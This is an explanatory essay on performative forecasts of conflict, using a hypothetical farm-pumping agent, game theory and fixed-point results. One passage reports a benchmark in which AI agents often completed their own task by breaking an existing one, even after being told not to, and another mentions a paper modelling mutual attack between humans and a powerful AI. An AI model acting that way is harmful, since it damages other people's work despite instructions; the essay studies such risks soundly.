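# Conflict forecasts that change the behaviour they predict

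## What a conflict checker does and how its forecasts feed back

A conflict checker is the part of an agent that forecasts how likely a planned action is to end in conflict and blocks the action if the likelihood is too high. The agent could be an AI system that books meeting rooms, drives a car or runs the pumps on a farm. The checker's forecasts are about people and other agents, who can find out how the agent behaves and adjust. A neighbour who hears that the agent forecasts a fight may prepare for one or try to avoid it. So a forecast of conflict can help cause or prevent the conflict, and a forecast that was right before anyone knew of it may be wrong afterwards.

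Researchers call a prediction that alters the outcome it predicts a performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Machine learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave it a mathematical form. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the field, from models of how people respond to a predictor in use to methods for training predictors that do well on the data that results from their use. Most of the work is theoretical, and few experiments measure real responses. Researchers usually add an invented reaction to an existing dataset instead. There appears to be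 no study of a conflict checker under that name, so the account here applies general results from this field and from game theory to it.

### Why an action alone is not a conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) considers settings where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. It defines conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton similarly calls a conflict costly if everyone involved prefers some other outcome to the one they got. An outcome consists of what all the parties did, so the same action can lead to conflict in one case and not in another. Pumping water out of a river, for example, may start a feud or may bother nobody. A checker therefore has to forecast what the other parties will do, as well as look at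 its own agent's plan.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 test cases in which an AI agent receives a task that needs something already in use, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. Needing the same resource does not by itself count as a conflict. A case qualifies only if the new task works when the resource is free, the existing task is healthy and really holds the resource, the new task then fails or falls short, and it works again once the existing task releases the resource. The existing task is an ordinary program that carries on regardless of what the agent intends, so it is easy to check for a conflict by running the two together. In 44.5% of runs, the agents finished their own task and broke the existing one. An instruction to leave existing tasks alone lowered that rate, but not to zero. Xie and colleagues conclude that agents need safeguards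 stronger than a prompt.

A trial run is much less informative about somebody who reacts. For a self-driving car, a merge that looks impossible often succeeds because another driver makes room. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, point out that a planner whose forecast of other cars ignores its own plan in effect assumes that nobody will react to it. Such a planner is too cautious, and in the extreme it never moves, which roboticists call the frozen-robot problem. More accurate forecasts of the same kind do not help, because they still leave out how other drivers react to the plan.

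### The river example

Agent A runs the pumps of a farm on a shared river. It can draw water (proceed) or leave it (hold). Its neighbour B can accept or resist, for example by posting guards and closing the channel to A's intake. Conflict means that A proceeds and B resists. A follows a threshold rule, proceeding if the forecast probability of conflict is 0.3 or lower and holding otherwise.

The rule doesn't specify which probability A should forecast. An unconditional forecast gives the chance that conflict will occur, whatever A ends up doing. A conditional forecast gives the chance of conflict if A takes a named action, here the chance that B resists if A draws. Suppose that chance is 0.6. A holds if given a conditional forecast of 0.6, and the forecast remains true of the action A did not take. A also holds if the 0.6 is an unconditional forecast, but conflict then cannot occur, so acting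 on the forecast makes it false. A threshold rule therefore needs conditional forecasts, and "forecast" below means a conditional one unless otherwise stated.

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) pose the conditional question, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They trained a model on logged driving and tested it on more than eight million pairs of vehicles. Giving the model one vehicle's future path reduced its error in predicting the other's path by roughly 10%. Distelzweig and colleagues reduce the computation such forecasts need by assuming that other drivers respond more to the intent behind a manoeuvre than to its exact path. Their planner makes one forecast for each of a few intents, then refines the path while keeping it close to the initial manoeuvre. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021)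 describes a market version of the same design, with one betting market per possible action and a decision rule that turns the market forecasts into a choice. A's checker also combines a conditional forecast with a rule.

Past records can mislead a conditional forecaster. Suppose B resists 10% of the time in wet years and 80% of the time in dry ones, and nine in ten of the years in which A has drawn water were wet. B resisted in 17% of those years, well under the threshold. If A now starts drawing every year, and half the years are dry, B will resist in 45%. The 17% figure describes the record correctly, but using it as a forecast treats A's drawing as a sign of a wet year, and drawing does not make a year wet. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) argues that a model must treat its own actions as interventions on the world and not as evidence about it. The two treatments agree when the model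 can observe the hidden cause, so A can avoid the error by forecasting wet and dry years separately. However, A cannot always know which conditions to separate. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that records hold only the responses to actions somebody took, so a forecast about an untried action rests on causal assumptions.

### How a forecast comes to influence the neighbour

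There are three routes from A's forecast to B's behaviour, and they call for different remedies.

The forecast determines whether A draws, and B can react when it sees the pumps running, even if it knows nothing about the checker. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a parallel in lending, where a bank's model forecasts that a customer is likely to default, so the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They add that the bank could perhaps solve this by forecasting default separately for each interest rate. A conditional forecast does the same for A.

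B can also react to a published forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) mentions the property site Zillow, whose house-price estimates affect sale prices. If A announces a 0.6 chance of a fight at the intake, B may hire guards or decide that the water is not worth a fight. Making the forecast conditional doesn't solve this, because the announcement changes what B would do if A drew water. Keeping the forecast secret prevents B from reacting to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe 1954 work by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who distinguished public predictions from private ones that have no effect on events. A's forecasts are never quite private in that sense, because A acts on them even if nobody else sees them.

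The remaining route is B's knowledge of A's rule, which can change B's behaviour even if every forecast is secret. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a hospital whose model picks out patients at high risk of readmission for extra care. A patient who knows about the extra care may exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview without ever seeing a risk score. B likewise doesn't need to see A's forecasts, or even know that the threshold is 0.3. Kehrenberg and colleagues think it unrealistic in most settings that people respond to a model's exact parameters, and more likely that they respond to rough features of its behaviour. After a few seasons of seeing A hold back whenever guards stand at the intake, B could post guards just to make A hold back.

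### Response maps, fixed points and calibration

The response map combines these influences into one function, f(p), which gives the actual probability of conflict when the forecast is p. For a conditional forecast, f(p) is the probability that B resists if A draws, once B has adjusted to whatever B knows. The adjustment may take time. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest hours for traffic that follows a navigation service and years for borrowers working out how a bank's model treats them.

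A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it remains accurate after everyone has responded to it. Take f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p as an invented example for the river. If A publishes a forecast of 0, B resists with probability 0.1, and if A publishes 0.6, B resists with probability 0.4. The only fixed point is 0.2. If A keeps its forecasts secret and B sees only whether the pumps run, f is flat, because B cannot respond to a number it has no way of knowing. The level of f can still depend on the rule, because knowing of the threshold may make B more or less likely to resist.

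Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use fixed points as their standard of an honest forecast. They do so because nobody can draw a useful conclusion from hearing p if f(p) may lie far from it. They also show that a map can have several fixed points. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate. If B responded to A's forecasts in the same way, one of these forecasts would let A draw water and the other two would stop it. Theorems from the 1950s guarantee at least one fixed point when the map has no jumps, but a threshold rule can create jumps.

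*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) calls a forecaster of yes-or-no outcomes calibrated if, among all the occasions on which the forecast is v, the event happens a fraction v of the time. If A is calibrated, B should resist one time in five when A's forecast is 0.2 and A draws. Unlike a fixed point, which concerns a single forecast and the response to it, calibration concerns a run of cases and can be checked against records. But A never draws when the forecast is above 0.3, so it never finds out whether those forecasts were right.

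### Chicken and Assurance

B's response depends on what B stands to gain, and two standard games cover many of the cases. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only their own choice. In the tables, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

In Chicken each side does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if both stand firm.

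| Chicken | B accepts | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | −7, −7 |
| A holds | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomizes. In one, A proceeds and B accepts. In the other, A holds and B resists, so B takes the spare water. If B resists with probability q, A's expected payoff is 4 − 11q from proceeding and 1 − q from holding. These are equal at q = 0.3, which justifies the threshold of 0.3. In another equilibrium, A proceeds and B resists at random, each with probability 0.3. The probability of conflict is then 0.3 if A proceeds, but 0.09 overall, because A proceeds only three times in ten. A strict threshold rule cannot produce this equilibrium, because A always proceeds at a forecast of 0.3.

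In an assurance situation, both parties would rather leave each other alone, but neither wants to be the only one showing restraint. Suppose the river fills a reservoir that A and B share, and water left in it is worth more to both than water taken now.

| Assurance | B accepts | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A proceeds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |

The equilibria are peace (A holds, B accepts) and conflict (A proceeds, B resists). *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies this game, also known as the security dilemma, to a human and a powerful AI system, with one equilibrium in which each attacks the other and one in which neither does. By the Pareto definition, every outcome here except peace counts as conflict, including the one where B closes the channel even though A never meant to draw water. In Chicken, only the outcome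 where A draws and B resists counts. The river example uses "conflict" in this narrower sense for both games.

If B learns that A is about to draw, B does better to accept in Chicken (0 instead of −7) and to resist in Assurance (1 instead of 0). Knowing A's rule also affects B differently in the two games. In Assurance, A gains by drawing only if B is more than 50% likely to resist, but the checker blocks drawing at those probabilities. An A that pursues its own payoff and obeys its checker therefore never draws, and a B who knows this has no reason to resist. In Chicken, a B who knows that A holds when resistance looks likely can get 4 by looking likely to resist.

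## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts of conflict

Whether a forecast of conflict helped to make itself true depends on what would have happened if nobody had heard it. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, builds this comparison into his definitions. A prediction is strongly reflexive if spreading it is enough to change whether it comes true. It is weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event. The prediction is self-fulfilling if that probability rises and self-defeating (Kopec's word is "self-frustrating") if it falls. He added the weak version because the strong one excludes anything that involves chance. In his example, a broadcast that Jones will win an election raises Jones's chances from under 0.1% to over 99.9%, but the prediction isn't strongly reflexive because Jones could still lose.

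These definitions cover predictions that something will happen, but a conflict checker gives probabilities. Kopec leaves probabilistic forecasts to later work, noting only that announcing a 90% chance might move the true chance closer to 90% or further away. The response map allows a more exact definition. Let s be the probability that B resists if A draws water and B has heard no forecast. A forecast p is self-fulfilling if it moves the probability from s in the direction of p, and self-defeating if it moves it in the opposite direction.

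Take the earlier map f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, and let the existing probability s be 0.2. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0 are both self-fulfilling, because they move the probability to 0.4 and 0.1, though neither is accurate. With f(p) = 0.24 − 0.2p, a forecast of 0.6 lowers the probability to 0.12 and a forecast of 0 raises it to 0.24, so both are self-defeating. As long as f(s) = s, meaning that announcing the existing probability doesn't change it, forecasts are self-fulfilling if the map rises and self-defeating if it falls. But f(s) may not equal s. If B takes any announcement as a sign that A is about to draw, even a low forecast may make resistance more likely, although the map rises.

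### Must the belief start out false?

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a narrower idea, a belief that is false at the start and leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. His main example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear it is insolvent. He also describes two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to produce the war. The prophet then cites the war as proof of having been right all along. Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

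Initial falsity is a clear enough test for a solvent bank, but it works badly for conflict. Two nations may already have had a 40% chance of fighting when they started to arm, so "war is coming" was neither plainly false nor plainly true at that point. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop the requirement and call a prophecy self-fulfilling if the predicted outcome happens because of how somebody used the prediction. The prophecy is transformative if the outcome would not otherwise have happened. In the river example, this would be the case if B meant to accept, but heard that a fight was likely, hired guards and fought. It is operative if the prediction caused the outcome but something else would have caused it anyway, for example if a drought would have led B to hire the guards a month later. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen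 (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, likewise write of predictions that steer the world towards some outcomes rather than others, without mentioning initial falsity.

Kopec would not count the operative case, because he thinks a self-fulfilling prediction has to affect whether the predicted event happens. The two accounts suit different purposes. If A is deciding whether to publish a forecast, it needs to know whether publishing makes a fight more likely, which is Kopec's comparison. Someone working out afterwards who caused the fight should count the operative case too, much as a camper who carelessly starts a forest fire is to blame even if lightning would soon have started one.

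King and Mertens also distinguish a change in the thing predicted from a change in how people measure it. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may teach that pupil better, or may just mark the same work more generously. A's crew could similarly record every argument at the intake as resistance whenever the forecast was high, which would make the checker's record look good even though B hadn't changed.

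### Trackers and hermits

A forecast of conflict tends to fulfil itself in Assurance, because B resists if A seems likely to draw. It tends to defeat itself in Chicken, where the same expectation leads B to accept. With the payoffs given earlier, B switches to resisting at a 50% chance that A will draw in Assurance, and to accepting at a 30% chance in Chicken.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) extends this contrast to a very large population in which each person either cooperates or defects. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as in Assurance. Bank depositors are an example, because each wants to withdraw if the others will. "Hermits" do the opposite, as in Chicken, like drivers choosing between two roads who each want the one the others avoid. A tracker cooperates if the share of people expected to cooperate is above a personal threshold,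 and a hermit cooperates if it is below one. After each round, people revise their expectations by a fraction α of their last error. If α is 0.5 and they expected 60% to cooperate but 40% did, they expect 50% next time.

In a population of trackers, almost any level of cooperation can sustain itself. A public forecast that everybody believes comes true whatever level it predicts. A private forecast, which nobody else hears, is generally unreliable because behaviour depends on expectations that may shift abruptly. If people only half believe a public forecast, it fails. Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who announces that 7/8 of the population will cooperate, knowing that the true figure will be half of whatever is announced. The actual figure is 7/16, as the forecaster privately expected.

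Hermits correct each other's errors. When they expect too much cooperation, they defect, which lowers expectations for the next round and leads more of them to cooperate. As long as people revise their expectations only partly (α below 1), the swings shrink and behaviour settles at a level that depends on payoffs, not on the forecast. A forecaster who announces that level will eventually be right, even without knowing how many people believe the announcement. The same holds for mixtures of hermits and trackers, and a population split equally between the two settles after a single revision. If everybody is a hermit and α is exactly 1, the swings never end, and the announcement is right only if everybody believes it from the start.

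So a correct public forecast may be easier to make where false forecasts defeat themselves. This surprising result depends on several conditions. Palacio-Vera argues from graphs, and his result for trackers assumes that cooperation rises one for one with the average expectation. Suppose instead that everybody believes a forecast of 70% cooperation. All the trackers with thresholds below 70% then cooperate, and they might be 90% of the population, which would make the forecast wrong. To come true, the forecast would have to be a fixed point, where the share who cooperate when everybody believes it equals the share it predicted. The result for hermits concerns where behaviour ends up after many rounds, but a feud over water may do its damage in the first. Palacio-Vera also assumes that no minimum number of defectors is needed to set off an event, whereas A's rule switches from drawing to holding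 at a single number.

That switch matters because the source of a forecast affects what B learns from it. If a river authority announces that a clash is likely, B can infer that A will probably draw, and so resists in Assurance and accepts in Chicken. If A's own checker publishes a 0.6 chance of conflict, and B knows that A holds whenever the forecast is above 0.3, B infers that A will hold. B then accepts in Assurance and resists by posting guards in Chicken. The threshold rule thus reverses the usual pattern, making the forecast of resistance self-defeating in Assurance and self-fulfilling in Chicken, although no clash follows because A doesn't draw.

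### How fear of attack can cause one

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the self-fulfilling case during the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asks whether two rational sides that both prefer peace could still attack because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. A later printing of the analysis (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because the other might, or because the other might think he is about to be shot.

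The payoffs to either side in Schelling's numerical example are these:

| | Other side waits | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is best for both, so neither has a basic reason to attack. Schelling adds a probability P that the other side attacks even though it shouldn't, through error, irrationality or preferences nobody knew about. Waiting is then worth 1 − 1.5P and attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.5P, so attacking is better if P is above 0.5. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h, a side should attack when P exceeds 1 − h.

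Suppose each side starts by putting P, the probability that the other will attack, at 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. A mistaken intelligence report then convinces the first side that the second will attack with probability 0.6. Waiting is now worth 0.1 to the first side and attacking 0.2, so it prepares to attack. The second side, which had no wish to fight, learns of the report and works out that the first side will attack. Waiting is now worth −0.5 to the second side and attacking 0, so it attacks as well, and an attack that the first side originally gave a probability of 0.2 has become certain.

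A forecast of 0.4 would have changed nothing, because waiting would still have been worth more than attacking (0.4 against 0.3). Schelling looked for a "multiplier" by which small fears feed on each other and grow, but he found none when both sides are calm and calculating. If the original danger is large enough to make one side attack, both do; otherwise both wait, and their fears about each other's fears add nothing. The response map for this example is flat up to 0.5 and then jumps to 1.

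Schelling does get a gradual spiral when he changes how decisions are made. If the householder's nervousness makes an accidental shot more likely, and each man's nervousness frightens the other, the danger rises step by step. A government that decides by vote can behave the same way, since a greater threat wins over more of its members. Schelling's most developed version involves a warning system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber. A side that fears attack more will set its system to react to weaker evidence. That raises the chance of a false alarm followed by "retaliation" against nothing, which gives the other side reason to make its own system more sensitive. The danger may level off or keep growing. In an invented example, if each side responds to a one-point rise in danger from the other with a half-point rise of its own, an initial rise of 2 points on one side grows to about 2.7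 there and 1.3 on the other. If each responds with more than one point, the danger keeps growing.

The same forecasts are less dangerous when there is less to gain from striking first. If a surprise attack succeeds only half the time, and a failed one is worth 0, the level of P above which attacking is the better choice rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the mistaken report of 0.6 does no harm. Schelling concludes that a side may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise the other, or even by paying to improve the other's alarm system. A checker that holds back when the forecast is high, rather than acting first, removes one step from the spiral, provided B knows that A responds this way.

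### How warnings prevent conflicts

*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes the standard example of a self-defeating forecast from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, growers believe the forecast and plant something else, and there is no glut. A forecast of conflict can defeat itself in the same way by leading one side to concede. In the Chicken version of the river example, suppose the river authority warns of a clash and puts the chance that A will draw at 0.6. Accepting is then worth 0.4 to B and resisting is worth −2.6, so B accepts, A draws, and there is no clash.

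If the warning persuades each side that the other will stand firm, both give way and the spare water goes unused. If each then expects the other to do next year what it did this year, both press their claims next year and the clash happens after all. Palacio-Vera finds the same endless alternation among hermits who fully correct their last error.

A warning can also prompt precautions that don't require anyone to give way, such as a warden at the intake or agreed pumping hours. Early-warning systems for wars exist largely to prompt such precautions. But some precautions look like preparations for a fight. In an Assurance game, if B responds to the warning by posting guards, A may conclude that B is more than 50% likely to resist. A would then gain by drawing if its checker allowed it, and the warning would have become self-fulfilling. In *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies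 in International Relations*, Houghton (2009) considers the "clash of civilizations" thesis self-negating at present but capable of becoming self-fulfilling. He argues that the theories that democracies and trading partners keep the peace with each other already have a self-fulfilling character.

Errors in self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to notice. King and Mertens imagine police captains who receive crime forecasts that a software bug has made random. One captain sends extra patrols wherever the forecasts point. The patrols record more crime there, so the forecasts look accurate. Another sends officers away from those places, finds little recorded crime, and has reason to suspect a fault. With a self-defeating forecast, a warning that worked looks like a false alarm, and an agent that "corrects" this apparent error may stop giving useful warnings.

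Kopec shows that the outcome of a forecast can even mislead people about whether the theory behind it was right. In one of his examples, three people vote, and an analyst uses a theory about the first voter to forecast that candidate X will win. If the analyst doesn't announce the forecast, X is three times as likely to win when the theory is true as when it is false. In one version, announcing the forecast makes the other two voters back X whenever the first does not. X is then certain to win if the theory is false but only 75% likely to win if it is true, so a correct forecast counts against the theory.

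### Four hard cases

The river authority may announce a clash in the hope of preventing one. If it says that a clash will happen and the warning works, the forecast is self-defeating by Kopec's test. If it says that a clash will happen unless somebody changes course, the forecast can remain true after B gives way. The second form is usually better for a warning, but it is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened if no one had changed course. Harel objects to definitions that depend on such unobservable comparisons. He would compare forecasts from the same theory at different times, and call the theory self-defeating if an earlier forecast was true, a later one was false, and people's reaction to believing the later one was enough to make it false. A could look for this pattern in its records, but a wet year between the two forecasts could also explain the change,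 and ruling that out still means asking what B would have done without the forecast.

B can phrase a threat as a prediction by telling A, "If you draw water, there will be trouble." B decides whether there is trouble. Suppose B would have resisted with probability 0.2 before speaking, but would resist with probability 0.9 afterwards because backing down would now be embarrassing. The conditional forecast is self-fulfilling. But A hears it and doesn't draw water, so the overall chance of a clash falls to 0, from 0.2 if A would otherwise have drawn. As a forecast that a clash will occur, the sentence is self-defeating, as B intended. B might protest that it was only predicting what its hot-headed guards would do. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, defends taking account of one's own predictable failings against the charge that this evades responsibility for them. But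 his argument rests on a duty to manage those failings, and if B took its guards' tempers seriously, it would keep them away from the intake. Whether B was sincere matters less for A's checker than whether making the remark changed what B will do.

Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, notes that the effect of a prediction depends on whom it reaches and whether they believe and act on it. Harel calls a theory self-defeating or self-fulfilling only relative to a particular set of people. In Chicken, if only B believes that a clash is coming, B gives way and A gets the water. If only A believes it, A gives way and B gets the water. The forecast fails in both cases. Schelling's example, in which a mistaken report says that the second side will probably attack, shows that the wording of a forecast matters too. If the first side believes the report and the second never hears of it,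 only the first attacks. A forecast of fighting would then have fulfilled itself, but the report would still be wrong because it predicted an attack by the second side.

**A forecast that changes only the timing.** Suppose B would have closed A's channel in August, and a published forecast leads B to close it in May. A forecast that B would resist by June is self-fulfilling on any of these definitions. Kopec would not call a forecast that B would resist by the end of September self-fulfilling, because its probability hasn't changed. King and Mertens would, and they would classify it as operative. They discuss a related medical case in which doctors expect a comatose patient to have a poor outcome and withdraw life support, and the patient's death then confirms the prognosis. Every forecast a conflict checker makes needs a date, because without one A could count a fight it had only postponed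 as prevented.

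## Whether an accurate forecast exists once it is known

Morgenstern's 1928 argument against published economic forecasts applies even to a forecaster who expects people to react. If the forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for this, people react to the adjusted forecast, which then needs adjusting again. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can work this out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Morgenstern thought the problem affected all predictions about society, not only economic ones.

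A conflict checker faces the same regress if B hears its forecasts. But an endless chain of corrections doesn't prove that every forecast is wrong. One might stay true after B reacts, and A could publish it at the start.

### The theorem of 1954

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a published price forecast can be accurate when suppliers react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts that year. All three concluded that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

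When the forecast is a single probability, an accurate forecast exists if the actual probability varies continuously with the forecast. Let f be a continuous function that maps each forecast p between 0 and 1 to the resulting actual probability, also between 0 and 1. Define g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the actual probability exceeds the forecast. Then g(0) = f(0), which cannot be negative, and g(1) = f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If g is zero at either end, the forecast there is accurate. Otherwise g starts positive and ends negative. Since g is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, by the intermediate value theorem. At that point f(p) = p, so the forecast is accurate.

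Simon illustrated the argument with a square that had the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side and a diagonal where the two are equal. A continuous line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal if it stays inside the square. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

Suppose voters like to help whoever seems to be losing, so that a candidate gets a share 1 − 0.8p of the vote when the published forecast is p. A forecast of 50% gives the candidate 60%, and a forecast of 60% gives 52%. A forecast of 5/9 (about 55.6%) comes true.

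The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster who keeps correcting will eventually reach an accurate forecast, provided the corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani objected in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that their theorem is not about successive corrections. Suppose a forecast of p gives the candidate a share of 1 − p. A forecast of 60% then produces 40%, the corrected forecast of 40% produces 60%, and the corrections alternate forever, even though a forecast of 50% would have been right without any correction.

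According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the economist John Muth built on the theorem in 1961 when he developed the theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations agree with the forecasts of the economic model that describes them. Modigliani and Simon both took a negative view of that theory. Their own, much narrower result shows that people's reactions don't by themselves rule out an accurate forecast, if the map is continuous and the forecaster could have made a correct forecast in secret.

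### Jumps in the response

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon was wrong to treat votes as continuous. Harel illustrates the objection with a town of ten voters, where a candidate's share can take only eleven values and can never be 25% or 62.4%. The physicist John Barrow similarly wrote in a letter to a newspaper that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

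The objection is correct, but it matters less when the possible results are closer together. In the example where the candidate's share is 1 − 0.8p, ten voters cannot produce 55.6%. If each result is rounded to the nearest whole vote, a forecast of five votes yields six and a forecast of six yields five, so no forecast is accurate. With ten thousand voters there is still no accurate forecast, but a forecast of 5,555 votes yields 5,556, which is a negligible error. In general, if no jump in the map from forecast to result is larger than some small amount, some forecast is accurate to within that amount.

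Forecasts of conflict are also less exposed to the objection than forecasts of vote counts, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1 even though B either resists or doesn't. The objection can hold only if the actual chance of a clash jumps as the published chance changes. If B gives way whenever the published chance is above 0.5, and otherwise resists, the actual chance drops from 1 to 0 at that point and no forecast is accurate. But if B's cut-off varies from season to season, and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the actual chance falls gradually as the published chance rises, and a forecast of 0.5 is accurate.

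Harel collects other sources of jumps. Øfsti and Østerberg, in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), criticised Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem, partly because the public hears rounded numbers and treats 42.8752% as 43%. Richard Henshel pointed out that shops price goods at $39.99 because many customers balk at $40, and suggested that the theorem, though logically sound, might describe nothing real. His suggestion goes too far, since a map with jumps can still have a fixed point. Harel concludes that one has to examine each case.

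Only a downward jump can remove every accurate forecast. A map that starts above the diagonal must either meet it or get below it by the right-hand edge. An upward jump can cross the diagonal only from below to above, so it never lets the map avoid a crossing. Schelling's example of surprise attack has an upward jump, and forecasts of 0.2 and 1 are both accurate there. Sudden self-fulfilling reactions may therefore leave a forecaster with too many accurate forecasts, while sudden self-defeating ones may leave none.

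In the extreme case, somebody wants the forecast to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins where one player must show his coin first. They accepted that no public forecast could then be correct, but thought such cases had little practical importance. Harel is less sure. Wheat growers under a government price cap might deliberately grow less than the official economist predicted, accepting a loss for a season so that the shortage discredits the economist and the minister raises the cap. B could discredit A's checker similarly by resisting whenever the published chance of a clash is low and accepting whenever it is high.

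### What the forecaster has to know

An accurate forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response map, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own accurate forecast. With the earlier map, f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the accurate forecast is 0.2 and A draws water. This map applies if B believes whatever A publishes. If B instead averages A's figure with its own guess of 0.6, the map becomes 0.25 + 0.25p. The accurate forecast is then 1/3, which is above A's threshold, so A holds. A cannot tell which forecast to publish unless it knows how much B trusts it.

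Harel thinks that people sometimes react so inventively that nobody could write down a response map. In his example, a physicist correctly calculates that, with existing technology, an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and the announcement leads an engineer to invent a way of stopping it. Harel accepts that inventions also make secret forecasts wrong, though a public forecast may prompt inventions that would not otherwise happen. The difficulty is smaller for probabilities, because A can estimate the chance that B will find some way to stop the pumps without knowing how B might do it.

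*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extends Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Its main result is that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

A hypothetical river case shows one way this could happen. A has a gauge that shows whether the water at the intake will be high or low this week, which are equally likely. B has no gauge and hires its guards in advance. The guards can wade to the intake when the water is low, so B hires more of them if it expects high water. If A draws water, the guards stop it with probability 0.2, plus 0.4 if the water is low, plus 0.4 times the probability B gives to high water.

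If A publishes one forecast for high water and another for low, B can tell the water level from the forecast. The probability of resistance is then 0.6 in both cases, so two different forecasts cannot both be right. If A publishes the same forecast in both cases, B learns nothing and gives high water a probability of 0.5. Resistance then has probability 0.4 when the water is high and 0.8 when it is low, so a single forecast cannot be right for both. The cause is again a jump, because B can work out the water level from even a tiny difference between the two forecasts. But if A ignores its gauge and publishes 0.6 every week, the forecast matches the average over all weeks, so it is accurate for someone who knows no more than B does.

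### A threshold rule can leave no accurate forecast

The jumps so far have come from B, but A's threshold rule also creates one. Suppose an insurer asks for an unconditional forecast of a clash this season, and A applies its threshold of 0.3 to that forecast. B ignores the forecast and resists with probability 0.6.

If the forecast is 0.3 or lower, A draws and the probability of conflict is 0.6, so the forecast is too low. If the forecast is above 0.3, A holds and the probability is 0, so the forecast is too high. Correcting the forecast doesn't help. A forecast of 0 leads A to draw, so the forecast is corrected to 0.6. That leads A to hold, so the next correction brings the forecast back to 0.

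Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use almost the same example. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher, so a model that keeps retraining on the latest data alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. They think such jumps are common wherever people choose actions by comparing a prediction with a cut-off. For example, schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. In data from public schools in Wisconsin, pupils just below the cut-off were much more likely to graduate than those just above it, which is a downward jump like the one on the river. Any rule that responds to a bad forecast by preventing the bad outcome will tend to produce such a jump.

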